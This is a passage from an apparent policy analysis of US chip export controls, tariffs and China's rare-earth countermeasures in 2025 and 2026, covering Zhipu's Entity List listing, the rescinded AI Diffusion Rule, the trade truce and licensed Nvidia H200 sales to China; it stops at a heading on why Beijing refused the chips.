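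In January 2025 BIS added Zhipu, which operates abroad as Z.ai, to the Entity List, which did not include DeepSeek. Researchers from Tsinghua University had founded Zhipu in 2019, and in 2022 they trained an early model, GLM-130B, on 768 Nvidia A100s. BIS accused the company of helping to modernise China's military through AI research. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and would not substantially affect its business.

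Its funding supports this. Zhipu already had backing from many government funds and from Alibaba and Tencent, according to The Business Times' *China’s Zhipu unveils new AI model, jolting race with DeepSeek*. Within about two months of its addition to the Entity List, investors linked to the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu had invested another 1.8 billion yuan, or about $250 million. In January 2026 Zhipu became the first large developer of language models to go public, raising roughly $560 million in Hong Kong. Its market value peaked at $137 billion that summer and had fallen to about $80 billion by August, Business Standard's *China's Z.ai to rival Anthropic, OpenAI in coding with new AI model* reported. By then, its subscriptions and other recurring sales were running at $1 billion a year, compared with total revenue of about $43 million in 2024.

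The MITRE researchers found the opposite for the average listed firm, whose revenue fell sharply. Zhipu sells software, so unlike ZTE it doesn't need American parts for each sale, and it is selling during an AI boom. Every Chinese developer was already barred from buying the best chips, so the listing mainly cut Zhipu off from weaker American chips, such as the H20, and other American technology.

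Zhipu has replaced some of this with Chinese hardware. In January 2026 it announced that it had trained an image generator entirely on Huawei chips, and by July it had finished a data centre with at least 10,000 Chinese-made chips for developing and running its models. It is less clear which chips trained its main language models. Zhipu was evidently short of computing power at times, since in early 2026 it limited new subscriptions to its coding service when demand exceeded its capacity.

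Zhipu has nevertheless released models quickly. GLM-5 came out in February 2026, with more than twice as many parameters as its predecessor. GLM-5.1 followed in April under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. One of Zhipu's own tests has a model rewrite code to run faster on GPUs. GLM-5.1 achieved a speedup of 3.6 times on this test and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 achieved 4.2, according to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1 can rethink its own coding strategy*. GLM-5.2 came out in June and GLM-5.3 in August, both using the same base of roughly 700 billion parameters.

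Zhipu released its latest model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November 2026. It builds on GLM-5 but runs 28 of its layers twice, which adds computation without adding parameters. Zhipu claims this makes a model of about 750 billion parameters as capable as one with 2 to 3 trillion, and plans to publish the weights after completing safety measures, according to Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop Transformer」で推論能力を強化、ウェイトも安全性対策後公開か* (2026). A design that saves memory would suit a developer using Chinese chips, for which high-bandwidth memory is scarce.

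A company that can rarely carry out a large new training run would also be expected to get most of a year's releases out of one base model, though doing so may simply make economic sense. Zhipu's managers planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters that would require much more computing power, in December, according to 吕 (2026), in *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. So far, Zhipu's record shows that an Entity List entry on its own does little to hold back a well-funded AI developer, though the wider chip controls may have hindered the company. There is also no sign that listing Zhipu won a concession from Beijing.

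### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in mid-January 2025. To limit smuggling and Chinese companies' use of rented chips abroad, the rule extended the licence requirement for advanced AI chips to almost the whole world, but exempted most buyers or capped the number of chips they could get. Companies had until 15 May to comply.

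The rule divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy freely. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes remained almost entirely cut off. The other roughly 120 countries each faced a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A government could double its cap by agreeing to security and technology commitments with Washington.

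Several exceptions softened the caps. A buyer outside the embargoed countries could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without the purchase counting against the national allowance. That was almost as many chips as DeepSeek had used for V3. A company that met strict security standards could apply to build data centres holding up to 320,000 H100s in one country over two years. Large American cloud companies could get a general authorisation, but had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7 percent in any one country of the middle group.

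The rule also restricted exports of the unpublished weights (parameters) of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. V3's main training run used about 3 × 10^24, roughly a thirtieth as many. A threshold based on training computation could therefore miss a very capable model if its developer trained it efficiently enough.

Supporters saw the caps as a way to keep the largest training clusters in the United States and allied countries and to reduce the number of chips that could leak to China. The rule would also have given Washington leverage over third countries that wanted more chips. Nvidia and Oracle argued that it would push buyers towards Chinese suppliers. That was a reasonable long-term worry but a weak one for 2025, when US officials expected Huawei to make few AI chips. The classification also offended friendly governments. The middle group included Poland, Switzerland, Israel,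 India and 17 of the European Union's 27 members.

On 13 May, two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The Commerce Department argued that the rule would have burdened companies, stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The administration wanted American chips to become the standard abroad and preferred to negotiate country by country. Trump was in the Gulf that week to announce AI investments with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, whereas the rule's basic cap would have allowed a tenth of that number over three years.

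On the same day BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate US export rules, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. It also warned against letting Chinese companies use American chips abroad to train models for military purposes. The promised replacement for the Diffusion Rule did not appear that year. The old rule stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until a new rule formally rescinded it in November 2026, so its caps were never tested as a way to slow Chinese developers.

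## 2025 and 2026: tariffs, critical minerals and the trade truce

President Trump began his second term by imposing tariffs on China. China responded with its own tariffs and then restricted rare earth exports, and the restrictions did more than the tariffs to change American policy. By the end of 2025, the United States had withdrawn or suspended several export controls while it negotiated over minerals. Most of the evidence from these two years concerns the power to win concessions, and much of it concerns China's power to win them from the United States.

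### From 10 percent to 145

Trump put a 10 percent tariff on Chinese goods on 4 February 2025 and raised it to 20 percent on 4 March, arguing that China had done too little to stop the fentanyl trade. Beijing at first responded selectively, putting tariffs on American coal, gas and farm products, requiring licences to export tungsten and four other metals, and opening an antitrust inquiry into Google. On 2 April Trump announced a further 34 percent "reciprocal" tariff. China matched it two days later, and by 12 April the American rate was 145 percent and the Chinese rate was 125 percent.

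The table shows the general tariff rates each government added from 2025. It leaves out ordinary customs duties, product exemptions, the US tariffs from Trump's first term, and tariffs on particular industries.

| From | US rate on Chinese goods | Chinese rate on US goods |
|---|---:|---:|
| 4 February 2025 | 10% | Selected goods only |
| 4 March 2025 | 20% | Selected goods only |
| Mid-April 2025 | 145% | 125% |
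| 14 May 2025 | 30% | 10% |
| 10 November 2025 | 20% | 10% |
| Late February 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| July 2026 | 12.5% | 10% |
| Proposed in November 2026 | 20%, or 40% if talks fail | No change announced |

The April rates lasted only until May, when officials met in Geneva and each government cut its rate by 115 percentage points for 90 days. After another meeting in Stockholm, they extended the arrangement to 10 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent repeatedly called the triple-digit rates untenable and compared them to a trade embargo, according to Prothom Alo's *US, China extend tariff truce by 90 days*. His comments gave Beijing good reason to doubt that Washington would keep such rates in place for long.

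### Rare earths and the London talks

On 4 April, the day it matched Trump's tariff, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium, and for magnets containing them. The requirement applied to buyers in every country. It was not formally a ban, but exporters had to wait for approvals. Chinese customs recorded magnet exports of 1,238 tonnes in May, 74 percent less than a year earlier. Shipments to the United States fell by 93 percent, to 46 tonnes. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week. Within about a month, the price of dysprosium in Europe had roughly tripled.

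China had promised at Geneva to suspend or remove the non-tariff measures it had taken since 2 April. Washington expected magnet shipments to recover and accused Beijing of breaking the agreement when they did not. Beijing complained about the warning BIS had issued on Huawei's Ascend chips the day after the Geneva deal. In late May the US government restricted sales to China of chip-design software, jet-engine parts and ethane, a raw material for plastics. The software was a strong source of pressure because American firms sell nearly all of it.

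The two sides settled this dispute in London on 9 and 10 June. China agreed to approve magnet exports faster, and by early July Washington had lifted the restrictions it had imposed in May. Magnet shipments to the United States rose to 353 tonnes in June. The deal mostly restored the situation of a few weeks earlier, so the software restriction did little to slow Chinese chip design and was useful to Washington mainly as a concession it could offer.

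Allowing sales of the H20 was a more substantial concession. In April, Washington had required Nvidia to get a licence to sell the chip to China, and in July it told the company that it would grant licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the administration had put this into the trade deal "with the magnets". His remark is the best evidence that China's control of rare earths won it access to AI chips. Rare earths may not have been the only reason, because Nvidia had also been lobbying the administration to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

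### The affiliates rule and China's October rules

On 29 September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed organisations, counting their stakes together. The list had previously covered named organisations but not their legally separate subsidiaries. Under the new affiliates rule, if one listed firm owned 30 percent of a chip designer and another owned 25 percent, exports to the designer needed the same licences as exports to its owners. Exporters therefore had to investigate who owned their customers. WireScreen, a company that maps Chinese ownership, estimated that the rule could raise the number of restricted Chinese firms from about 1,300 to about 20,000.

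The rule quickly caused trouble for an ally. Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars, belonged to the Chinese company Wingtech, which was on the Entity List. The Dutch government took control of Nexperia at the end of September. It cited management failures, but US officials had told it that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to get an exemption. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's factory in Guangdong, and carmakers on several continents ran short of parts.

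China's main response came on 9 October, when the Ministry of Commerce added five more rare earths to its licensing list and, for the first time, claimed control over some rare-earth products made abroad. Foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export magnets and certain other products if listed Chinese materials made up 0.1 percent or more of their value, or if the manufacturer had used Chinese refining or magnet-making technology. The ministry would review applications case by case if they involved logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, the most advanced memory chips, the machines to make either, or AI with possible military uses. It would normally refuse licences to companies on its own blacklists and to their majority-owned subsidiaries.

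China's rules closely followed American export rules, including the foreign direct product rule and the affiliates rule. If China had enforced them, officials in Beijing would have had a say in the supply of materials to TSMC and ASML. Triolo argues that US chip controls forced Beijing to build a serious export control system, and that this system will constrain Washington for a decade. China had been preparing the system since 2022, however, and applied it to rare earths in direct response to tariffs. On 10 October, Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff and restrictions on exports of critical software.

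### What each side gave up

Negotiators agreed the outline of a truce in Kuala Lumpur, and Trump and Xi confirmed it in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. Most of the measures it relaxed were less than a year old.

| Measure | Country | Introduced | Under the 2025 truce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fentanyl tariff | US | February to March 2025 | Cut from 20% to 10% |
| Additional 24% tariff | Both | April 2025 | Suspension extended for a year |
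| Affiliates rule | US | September 2025 | Suspended for a year |
| Special port fees on each other's ships | Both | October 2025 | Suspended for a year |
| Wider rare-earth rules | China | October 2025 | Suspended for a year |
| Licensing of seven rare earths | China | April 2025 | Kept, but with easier licences promised |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony | China | December 2024 | Suspended to 27 November 2026 |
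| Limits on AI chips, memory and chipmaking tools | US | 2022 to 2024 | Unchanged |

China also lifted tariffs of up to 15 percent on soybeans and some other American farm products, as ETV Bharat's *China Extends Suspension Of Extra 24% Tariff on US Goods* (2025) reported. According to the White House, Beijing promised to end its investigations of American chip companies and to buy 12 million tonnes of American soybeans by the end of the year and 25 million tonnes in each of the next three years. The US government extended 178 product exemptions from its older China tariffs, a step the trade representative's office linked to the deal (USTR, 2025).

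The truce's published terms included the suspension of an export control that affected the chip industry, the affiliates rule, which would have made it much harder for Huawei and other listed firms to buy through subsidiaries. Washington suspended the rule after six weeks, too soon to show how far it could have slowed Chinese AI. The government gave up better enforcement of its existing controls but left its limits on chip performance unchanged. After meeting Xi, Trump told reporters that they had not discussed Nvidia's best chips, the Blackwell generation. In December he approved sales of the older H200 in return for a 25 percent charge, but this was not part of the truce's published terms.

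Beijing suspended its ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which it had imposed in retaliation for the December 2024 controls on memory and equipment. Washington kept those controls in force, but it cut tariffs and made a concession on the affiliates rule in return for Beijing's whole package of concessions.

The truce may also have discouraged new US restrictions. Triolo reports that in February 2026 the Defense Department withdrew an updated list of Chinese "military companies" under pressure from the White House. He treats this as a sign of weakening support for the policy at the top of the administration, though a wish to protect the truce would also explain the withdrawal.

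### The courts and the replacement tariffs

Trump based his 2025 China tariffs on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president "regulate" imports during a national emergency. The law does not specifically authorise tariffs (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and on 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that it does not allow them. The Court distinguished the power to regulate imports from the power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress (Paul, Weiss, *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*). By early October the customs service had refunded $126 billion to importers (Mondaq, *Tariff Recovery Litigation*, 2026).

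The administration replaced the lost tariffs in stages. It first imposed a 10 percent tariff on nearly all countries under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs of up to 15 percent for 150 days to deal with a large balance-of-payments deficit. In May, a trade court found this tariff unlawful too. But the ruling was narrow and an appeals court suspended it, so the tariff stayed in force until it expired in July, according to The Procurement Lawyer's *IEEPA Tariffs Struck Down, Replacement Tariffs Expired* (2026).

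Since then, the government has relied on Section 301 of the same act, under which the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) can impose tariffs after investigating an unfair trade practice. Trump's first-term tariffs on China, which rest on this law, still cover $370 billion of imports, according to Mondaq's *USTR Launches Broad Section 301 Investigations Regarding Excess Capacity In Manufacturing Sectors*. In July 2026 USTR added a 12.5 percent tariff on Chinese goods, accusing China and about 60 other economies of failing to keep forced labour out of their supply chains. Small importers challenged the tariff in court, according to News From The States' *Trump used impossible foreign labor standards as tariff workaround, small businesses say* (2026). The case was still open in late October.

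The second Section 301 inquiry concerned manufacturing overcapacity. USTR claims that subsidies and cheap state lending lead Chinese factories to produce more than the market would support. It announced its findings on 25 November and proposed a combined rate of 20 percent for most Chinese goods. Importers already paying the 12.5 percent forced-labour tariff would pay another 7.5 percentage points. Some listed products would face a rate of 10 percent, and others would be exempt. Wiley Rein's *USTR Announces Affirmative Section 301 Determinations And Proposes New Tariffs* (2026) identifies no explicit deduction for the forced-labour tariff in the 10 percent group, while Kelley Drye's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Overcapacity Tariffs On 14 Of 16 Economies Investigated* (2026) suggests there is one. The disagreement may matter little, because many products in that group appear to be exempt from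 the forced-labour tariff.

Bloomberg Economics estimates that the proposals would bring the average US tariff on Chinese goods to about 31 percent, close to its level before the Supreme Court ruling, according to Business Standard's *Trump seeks to keep leverage over Xi with 40% China tariff threat*. If talks with China fail, USTR may instead set the combined rate at up to 40 percent for all Chinese goods. Under the truce, Washington could reimpose a suspended 24 percent tariff, but that tariff also depended on IEEPA, and the Court's ruling removed it. The 40 percent proposal gives the administration a threat of similar size.

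This threat is slower, however. In April 2025 Trump could raise tariffs by 50 percentage points overnight. The new proposal is open for public comment until 5 January 2027, with a hearing from 25 January, and Sheppard's *Capacity For More Tariffs?* (2026) notes that it has no effective date. Washington is therefore unlikely to have the 40 percent rate in force when the tariff truce expires on 10 January. But the slower process produces a tariff that courts are less likely to strike down. Deborah Elms, a trade specialist at the Hinrich Foundation, told Bloomberg that two overlapping tariffs would also let USTR adjust one if it lost a case over the other.

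### How tariffs affect AI

Tariffs could slow Chinese AI by reducing what companies have to spend. China's exports to the United States fell by about 20 percent in 2025, but its total exports rose by 5.5 percent as manufacturers sold more elsewhere, according to Chinese customs. The companies that lost American orders mostly make goods such as furniture, clothing and machinery, while Chinese AI developers depend on money from advertising, cloud services, investors and the state. In February 2025, Alibaba announced that it would spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. It promised to spend more in September, after the worst of the tariff war.

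The drop in exporters' research spending during Trump's first trade war could affect AI over time, for instance through electronics firms that supply data centres, but that finding can't readily be applied to DeepSeek or ByteDance. No one has measured the direct effect of tariffs on Chinese AI, though the available evidence suggests it is small.

China's tariffs also did little to raise the price of foreign AI chips. On 11 April 2025 the China Semiconductor Industry Association told importers that a chip's origin for customs purposes is the country where its wafer was made. Nvidia's processors therefore counted as Taiwanese and avoided the 125 percent tariff on American goods. The rule favoured TSMC over Intel and other companies that manufacture in the United States.

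Tariffs raised costs for American data centres, but the government protected them from most of the increase. On 11 April 2025 it exempted computers, servers and chips from the reciprocal tariffs. The fentanyl tariff still applied to those made in China, but most AI servers for the American market come from Taiwan and Mexico. At the end of April Meta raised its planned capital spending for the year from $60 to $65 billion to $64 to $72 billion. It attributed the increase to more AI data centres and higher hardware costs, and its finance chief linked the hardware costs to uncertainty over trade. Because the extra $4 to $7 billion also covers the additional data centres, it is a generous upper limit on what Meta expected tariffs to cost it.

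Chinese transformers, batteries, cables and cooling equipment are more exposed to tariffs than servers. If Chinese parts made up 5 percent of the cost of a data centre, a 20 percent tariff on them would add 1 percent to the total. The increase could be larger for some parts. According to Sheppard, the overcapacity proposal would let the new duty apply on top of existing national-security tariffs, such as those on steel, for Chinese goods but not for other countries' goods. Unless servers are exempt, the proposed 15 percent rate for Taiwan could matter more to American AI companies than any tariff aimed at China.

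The US could also impose a tariff on older Chinese chips. In December 2025 USTR found that China was unfairly seeking to dominate that market, but it put off any new tariff and promised to reconsider by May 2027 (Ransdell, 2025, *USTR Schedules Additional Section 301 Tariffs On Chinese Semiconductors*). Such a tariff would cost Chinese foundries some income. SMIC makes both older chips and Huawei's AI processors, so the loss might eventually affect AI, but Beijing has subsidised SMIC heavily and could make up the difference.

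Tariffs have affected AI mainly through bargaining. Beijing responded to the 2025 tariffs with rare-earth controls, which helped persuade Washington to allow H20 sales to China and suspend the affiliates rule. In this way, US tariffs probably loosened the chip controls. Tariffs could also protect the controls by making retaliation more expensive for China. Wendy Cutler, a former senior US trade official, told Bloomberg in November 2026 that Washington was using possible higher tariffs to secure rare-earth shipments and farm sales.

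### What China can withhold

#### Rare earths and magnets

China's strongest option is the licensing system it introduced in April 2025, which the truce did not abolish. China makes roughly 90 percent of the world's rare-earth magnets, which data centres use in hard drives and cooling fans. In some uses, manufacturers can switch to weaker ferrite magnets or to motors without magnets, and they can reduce the dysprosium in each rare-earth magnet. Those changes usually require redesigning a product, which takes months or years.

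Yttrium, another of the seven licensed elements, protects the inside of etching machines and the blades of gas turbines, which power some new data centres. In November 2025 Reuters reported that yttrium's price in Europe had risen to more than forty times its level at the start of the year. The increase came after the London agreement, so the promise of faster licences had not ended every shortage.

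The United States has begun spending public money to replace Chinese rare earths. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which owns the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. The company planned to open a large magnet factory in 2028. The Australian firm Lynas began producing dysprosium in Malaysia in May 2025. Triolo expects US dependence on China to last for years, especially in missile guidance, and doubts that China will ever license magnets for the American military.

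Cutting off magnet exports would cost China little at first, because they are worth only a few billion dollars a year out of total exports of more than $3.5 trillion. Each shortage does China more harm by giving foreign governments a reason to pay for competing mines and factories. China would also risk its remaining exports to the United States if the truce collapsed. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University, a former adviser to the Chinese Foreign Ministry, was nevertheless confident in September 2026 that American negotiators would keep coming back to ask for magnets, according to Finance.ua's *США та Китай продовжили торговельне перемир’я до 2027 року*.

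#### Gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite

China began requiring licenses to export gallium and germanium in August 2023, graphite that December and antimony in September 2024. Its December 2024 export ban applied only to the United States. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items* (2026) explains that the ban covered gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials such as synthetic diamond, while graphite faced stricter checks on buyers and uses.

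China produced 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium in 2025, about 80 percent of natural graphite and 36 percent of mined antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Gallium is used in power chips and some of the lasers that send data between servers, germanium in optical fibre, and antimony in ammunition and flame retardants. Graphite is needed for lithium-ion batteries, including backup batteries in data centres. China also dominates the market for synthetic graphite, which manufacturers can use instead of natural graphite.

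The price of germanium in Europe rose from a little over $1,000 a kilogram in early 2023 to nearly $5,000 in September 2025, the Financial Times reported, and the price of antimony more than quadrupled between early 2024 and mid-2025. The economic damage was much smaller than these increases suggest, because industry needs only small amounts of these minerals. In 2024 the US Geological Survey estimated that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium exports would reduce American output by $3.4 billion, or about 0.01 percent. A company that pays $30,000 for an AI processor will hardly notice a higher price for the gallium in a laser, so the danger to data centres comes from shortages.

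Traders also found ways around the ban. Reuters found that the United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December 2024 and April 2025, more than in almost the previous three years combined. Neither country mines much antimony, and the trade data suggested that traders were sending Chinese material through them. China thus had the same difficulty enforcing its mineral ban as the United States has enforcing its chip controls.

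Plants outside China could replace Chinese gallium fairly quickly by mining standards, since refiners can recover it while producing alumina from bauxite. In October 2025, the United States, Japan and Australia announced a plant in Western Australia that could supply up to a tenth of world demand. Korea Zinc plans to produce germanium from 2028. The obstacle is that Chinese producers could cut prices as soon as a new plant opened, making it unprofitable without state support.

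#### Investigations and blacklists

China can investigate American companies or block their mergers without admitting a political motive. In May 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's memory chips. Micron warned that half its sales to customers based in mainland China and Hong Kong were at risk, or a low double-digit percentage of its worldwide revenue. China could impose the ban with little harm to itself because Samsung, SK Hynix and Chinese suppliers could replace most of what Micron sold. China opened an antitrust investigation of Nvidia in December 2024, a week after the US controls on memory, and one of Qualcomm in October 2025.

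Nvidia is harder to replace than Micron, so forcing it out would slow Chinese AI at least as much as it hurt the company. Beijing has discouraged H20 purchases since mid-2025, which suggests that it will accept some of that slowdown. Investigations also make foreign companies warier of investing in China when the government wants to attract them.

China's "unreliable entity list" can bar a company from trading with or investing in China. In October 2025 the government added TechInsights, the Canadian firm that had found TSMC's die in a Huawei processor. Skydio, a small American drone maker, lost its battery supplier after China imposed separate sanctions on it in October 2024, and it limited customers to one battery per drone for several months. Larger firms can usually find another supplier, so blacklisting works best against companies that need a single Chinese part.

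#### Withheld purchases

In 2024 China bought about half of American soybean exports, worth $12.6 billion. Chinese buyers placed no orders for the 2025 harvest until shortly before the truce and bought from Brazil and Argentina instead. The Trump administration announced $12 billion in aid to farmers in December 2025. China had been shifting to Brazilian soybeans since the first trade war, so it could manage without American ones for a season, though it paid higher prices.

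China can also withhold aircraft orders, but airlines that turn away from Boeing must wait years for an Airbus. China's own passenger jet, the C919, uses engines from a joint venture of the American company GE, and Washington used that dependence when it restricted engine parts in May 2025. Withholding purchases gives American farmers and manufacturers a reason to press the White House for a deal, but it does not directly affect American AI.

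### The truce in late 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and the two governments agreed to set up a joint Board of Trade to discuss tariff cuts. China's commitments included an initial order for 200 Boeing aircraft and annual farm purchases worth tens of billions of dollars, according to US statements collected in Mondaq's *A Rare Opportunity* (2026). USTR kept the option to return tariffs to the Busan deal's level.

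When Xi visited Washington in September, the two leaders extended the truce from 10 November to 10 January 2027. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the United States had considered an extension of three to six months, while Beijing had wanted a longer one. The Business Times' *China extends pause on 24% US tariffs to January, keeps 10% rate* reported that China's suspended 24 percent tariff and port fees can return on the new deadline. China's October 2025 rare-earth rules can also return then. The suspension of the affiliates rule presumably runs to January too, because it was part of the Kuala Lumpur arrangement that the leaders extended.

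The September summit also produced a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction (Mondaq, *U.S.-China “30-for-30” Tariff Lists Are Out, But Rates And Timing Are Not*, 2026). *US, China agree on $60 billion in tariff cuts on goods* (Miller, 2026) apparently adds the two countries' lists together. Both figures are the value of the goods covered, based on 2024 trade data, not the tax importers would save. Removing a 20 percent duty from everything on the US list would save about $6 billion a year.

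US officials said about 90 percent of the products would fall to ordinary customs rates, according to Anews' *US, China agree on reciprocal tariff-cut lists covering $30B each in imports* (2026), but the published documents set neither rates nor a start date. The American list has 77 product categories, including toys and small appliances but not toys with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. China's has 1,619, mostly farm goods, coal, wood products, cosmetics and medical devices. The lists contain almost nothing that matters for AI. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. additional tariffs on China, other economies* (2026) reported that neither government had begun the cuts by late November and that a Chinese spokesman had urged Washington to speed up its procedures. He noted that USTR had exempted the listed goods from its overcapacity proposal, so their importers may avoid a new tariff, though for now they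 still pay the existing ones.

Each side accuses the other of failing to keep its promises. In September US officials claimed China was $17 billion behind on farm purchases and was delaying rare-earth shipments. In early November Greer again asked for "concrete actions" on both. China objected to new US restrictions, above all a November rule on Chinese companies' use of AI chips in data centres abroad. Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, claiming the rule violated the two leaders' understandings.

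Beijing did not carry out that threat in November, although it could have retaliated simply by letting its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony expire on 27 November. On 24 November it extended the suspension to 27 January. The same day, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told Bloomberg that Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce and could still escalate if Washington went further.

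Chinese officials may have held back because they feared higher tariffs or still hoped to win looser chip controls from Trump. They also had domestic reasons for wanting stability before the Communist Party congress in 2027. Whatever their reasons, China did not immediately cut off mineral supplies to the United States in response to a major new chip control, though many had expected it to after the confrontation of October 2025.

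The tariff proposal the next day did not end the truce either. According to The Business Times' *China dismisses US tariff prospect as ‘political manoeuvring’*, Greer said China understood that the United States would keep some tariffs, and Beijing had already called a rate of about 20 percent consistent with the truce. The alternative rate of 40 percent is much more dangerous to the truce. An unnamed US official told Bloomberg that it could apply if China failed to comply with the 2025 deal, but the US government has not defined what would count as failure, so Beijing cannot know which purchases or mineral shipments would be enough to avoid it.

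Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November but did not announce a start date for the tariff cuts, NDTV reported. They planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in December. The two governments had extended the main suspensions only into January and had not agreed on what would replace them.

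## 2025 and 2026: licensed Nvidia sales and China's own AI chips

During the tariff war and the truce, Washington repeatedly changed its policy on selling AI chips to China. It banned Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, allowed it again that summer and approved the much faster H200 in December. Beijing then kept most of the approved chips out, although Chinese chipmakers could not produce enough to replace them. These events are evidence about both kinds of US leverage, withholding chips to slow Chinese AI and offering them in a bargain.

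### From the H20 ban to the H200

The April 2025 licence requirement left Nvidia no time to fill pending orders for the H20, which it had designed for China and could not sell elsewhere. The company wrote off $4.5 billion of stock, according to Observer's *Nvidia Posts Record Revenue But Faces $4.5B Hit from China Chip Ban* (2025). PC Gamer's *Nvidia's Hopper GPUs are now dead to the Chinese market* reported that Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales in the next. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company could not weaken its Hopper chips (which include the H100, H200 and H20) any further to comply.

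Washington agreed to license the H20 in July, partly to settle the dispute over rare earths. In August the White House confirmed that the government would take 15 percent of revenue from sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308 in China, according to Axios' *Trump draws GOP criticism on Nvidia AI chip deal* (2025). John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, objected that the payments gave officials an incentive to license technology that would improve Chinese AI. The committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, complained that they made American security principles look "negotiable for the right fee", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025). American companies would have paid the money, so it was not a concession from Beijing. The sum was also small, because Nvidia sold only about $50 million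 worth of H20s in the quarter to October 2025.

In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a 25 percent share. The H200 has the same processing performance as the H100 but more memory. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, US officials apparently hoped that selling it while withholding Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips would slow China's push for chip independence without giving up the American lead.

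### Why the charge is an import duty

The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The Supreme Court has read this as banning any tax that directly burdens exports, though the government may charge a fee for a service it provides (Reason (2025)). A fixed share of Nvidia's revenue would be hard to justify as a fee for a service. The law authorizing the export controls also bars the government from charging for licence applications.

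The administration's solution was to tax the chips on their way into the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan and could ship it straight to China, but the new licensing rule requires an American laboratory to test the chips first, so they have to pass through US customs, which can collect a 25 percent duty. Trump imposed the duty in January 2026 under Section 232, which allows tariffs on imports that threaten national security.

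The order, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), exempts chips for American data centres, research, startups, consumer and industrial products, and public bodies. As Reason (2026) points out, that leaves little to tax except chips bound for other countries. The order also rules out drawback, the refund that importers can normally claim when they re-export goods. It cites American dependence on foreign chips to justify the duty and doesn't mention China or the H200. But because the duty exempts nearly every American use, it gives companies little reason to make chips in the United States.

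CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) describes the duty as, in effect, a 25 percent export fee, and Fritz (2026), in *How the Trump Administration Found a Constitutional Workaround*, argues that it achieves what the Constitution forbids. The February 2026 ruling against Trump's emergency tariffs did not affect the duty, because that case concerned a different law. A court might still treat it as a disguised export tax, but Nvidia, which pays the duty, had lobbied for the sales and so had little reason to sue.

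### The licence conditions

Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. It covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so officials seem to have set the limit just above it. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, which stops Nvidia from designing a new one to fit the limits. To qualify, an exporter has to show that:

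- Chinese orders will not delay American ones or take foundry capacity from them;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of its shipments to US users;
- the buyer is not barred and will not put the chips to military use;
- the buyer will screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access;
- an independent American laboratory has confirmed the chip's specifications, which it can do by testing a sample.

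The volume limit is fairly loose because it appears to count all past US sales of a product as well as new ones. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s in the United States, it could send 500,000 to China.

The new policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. The presumption of denial still applies to chips for a Chinese company's data centre in another country. Alibaba might therefore get a licence to use H200s in Hangzhou, but an application to use them in Malaysia would normally be denied.

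### Why Beijing refused

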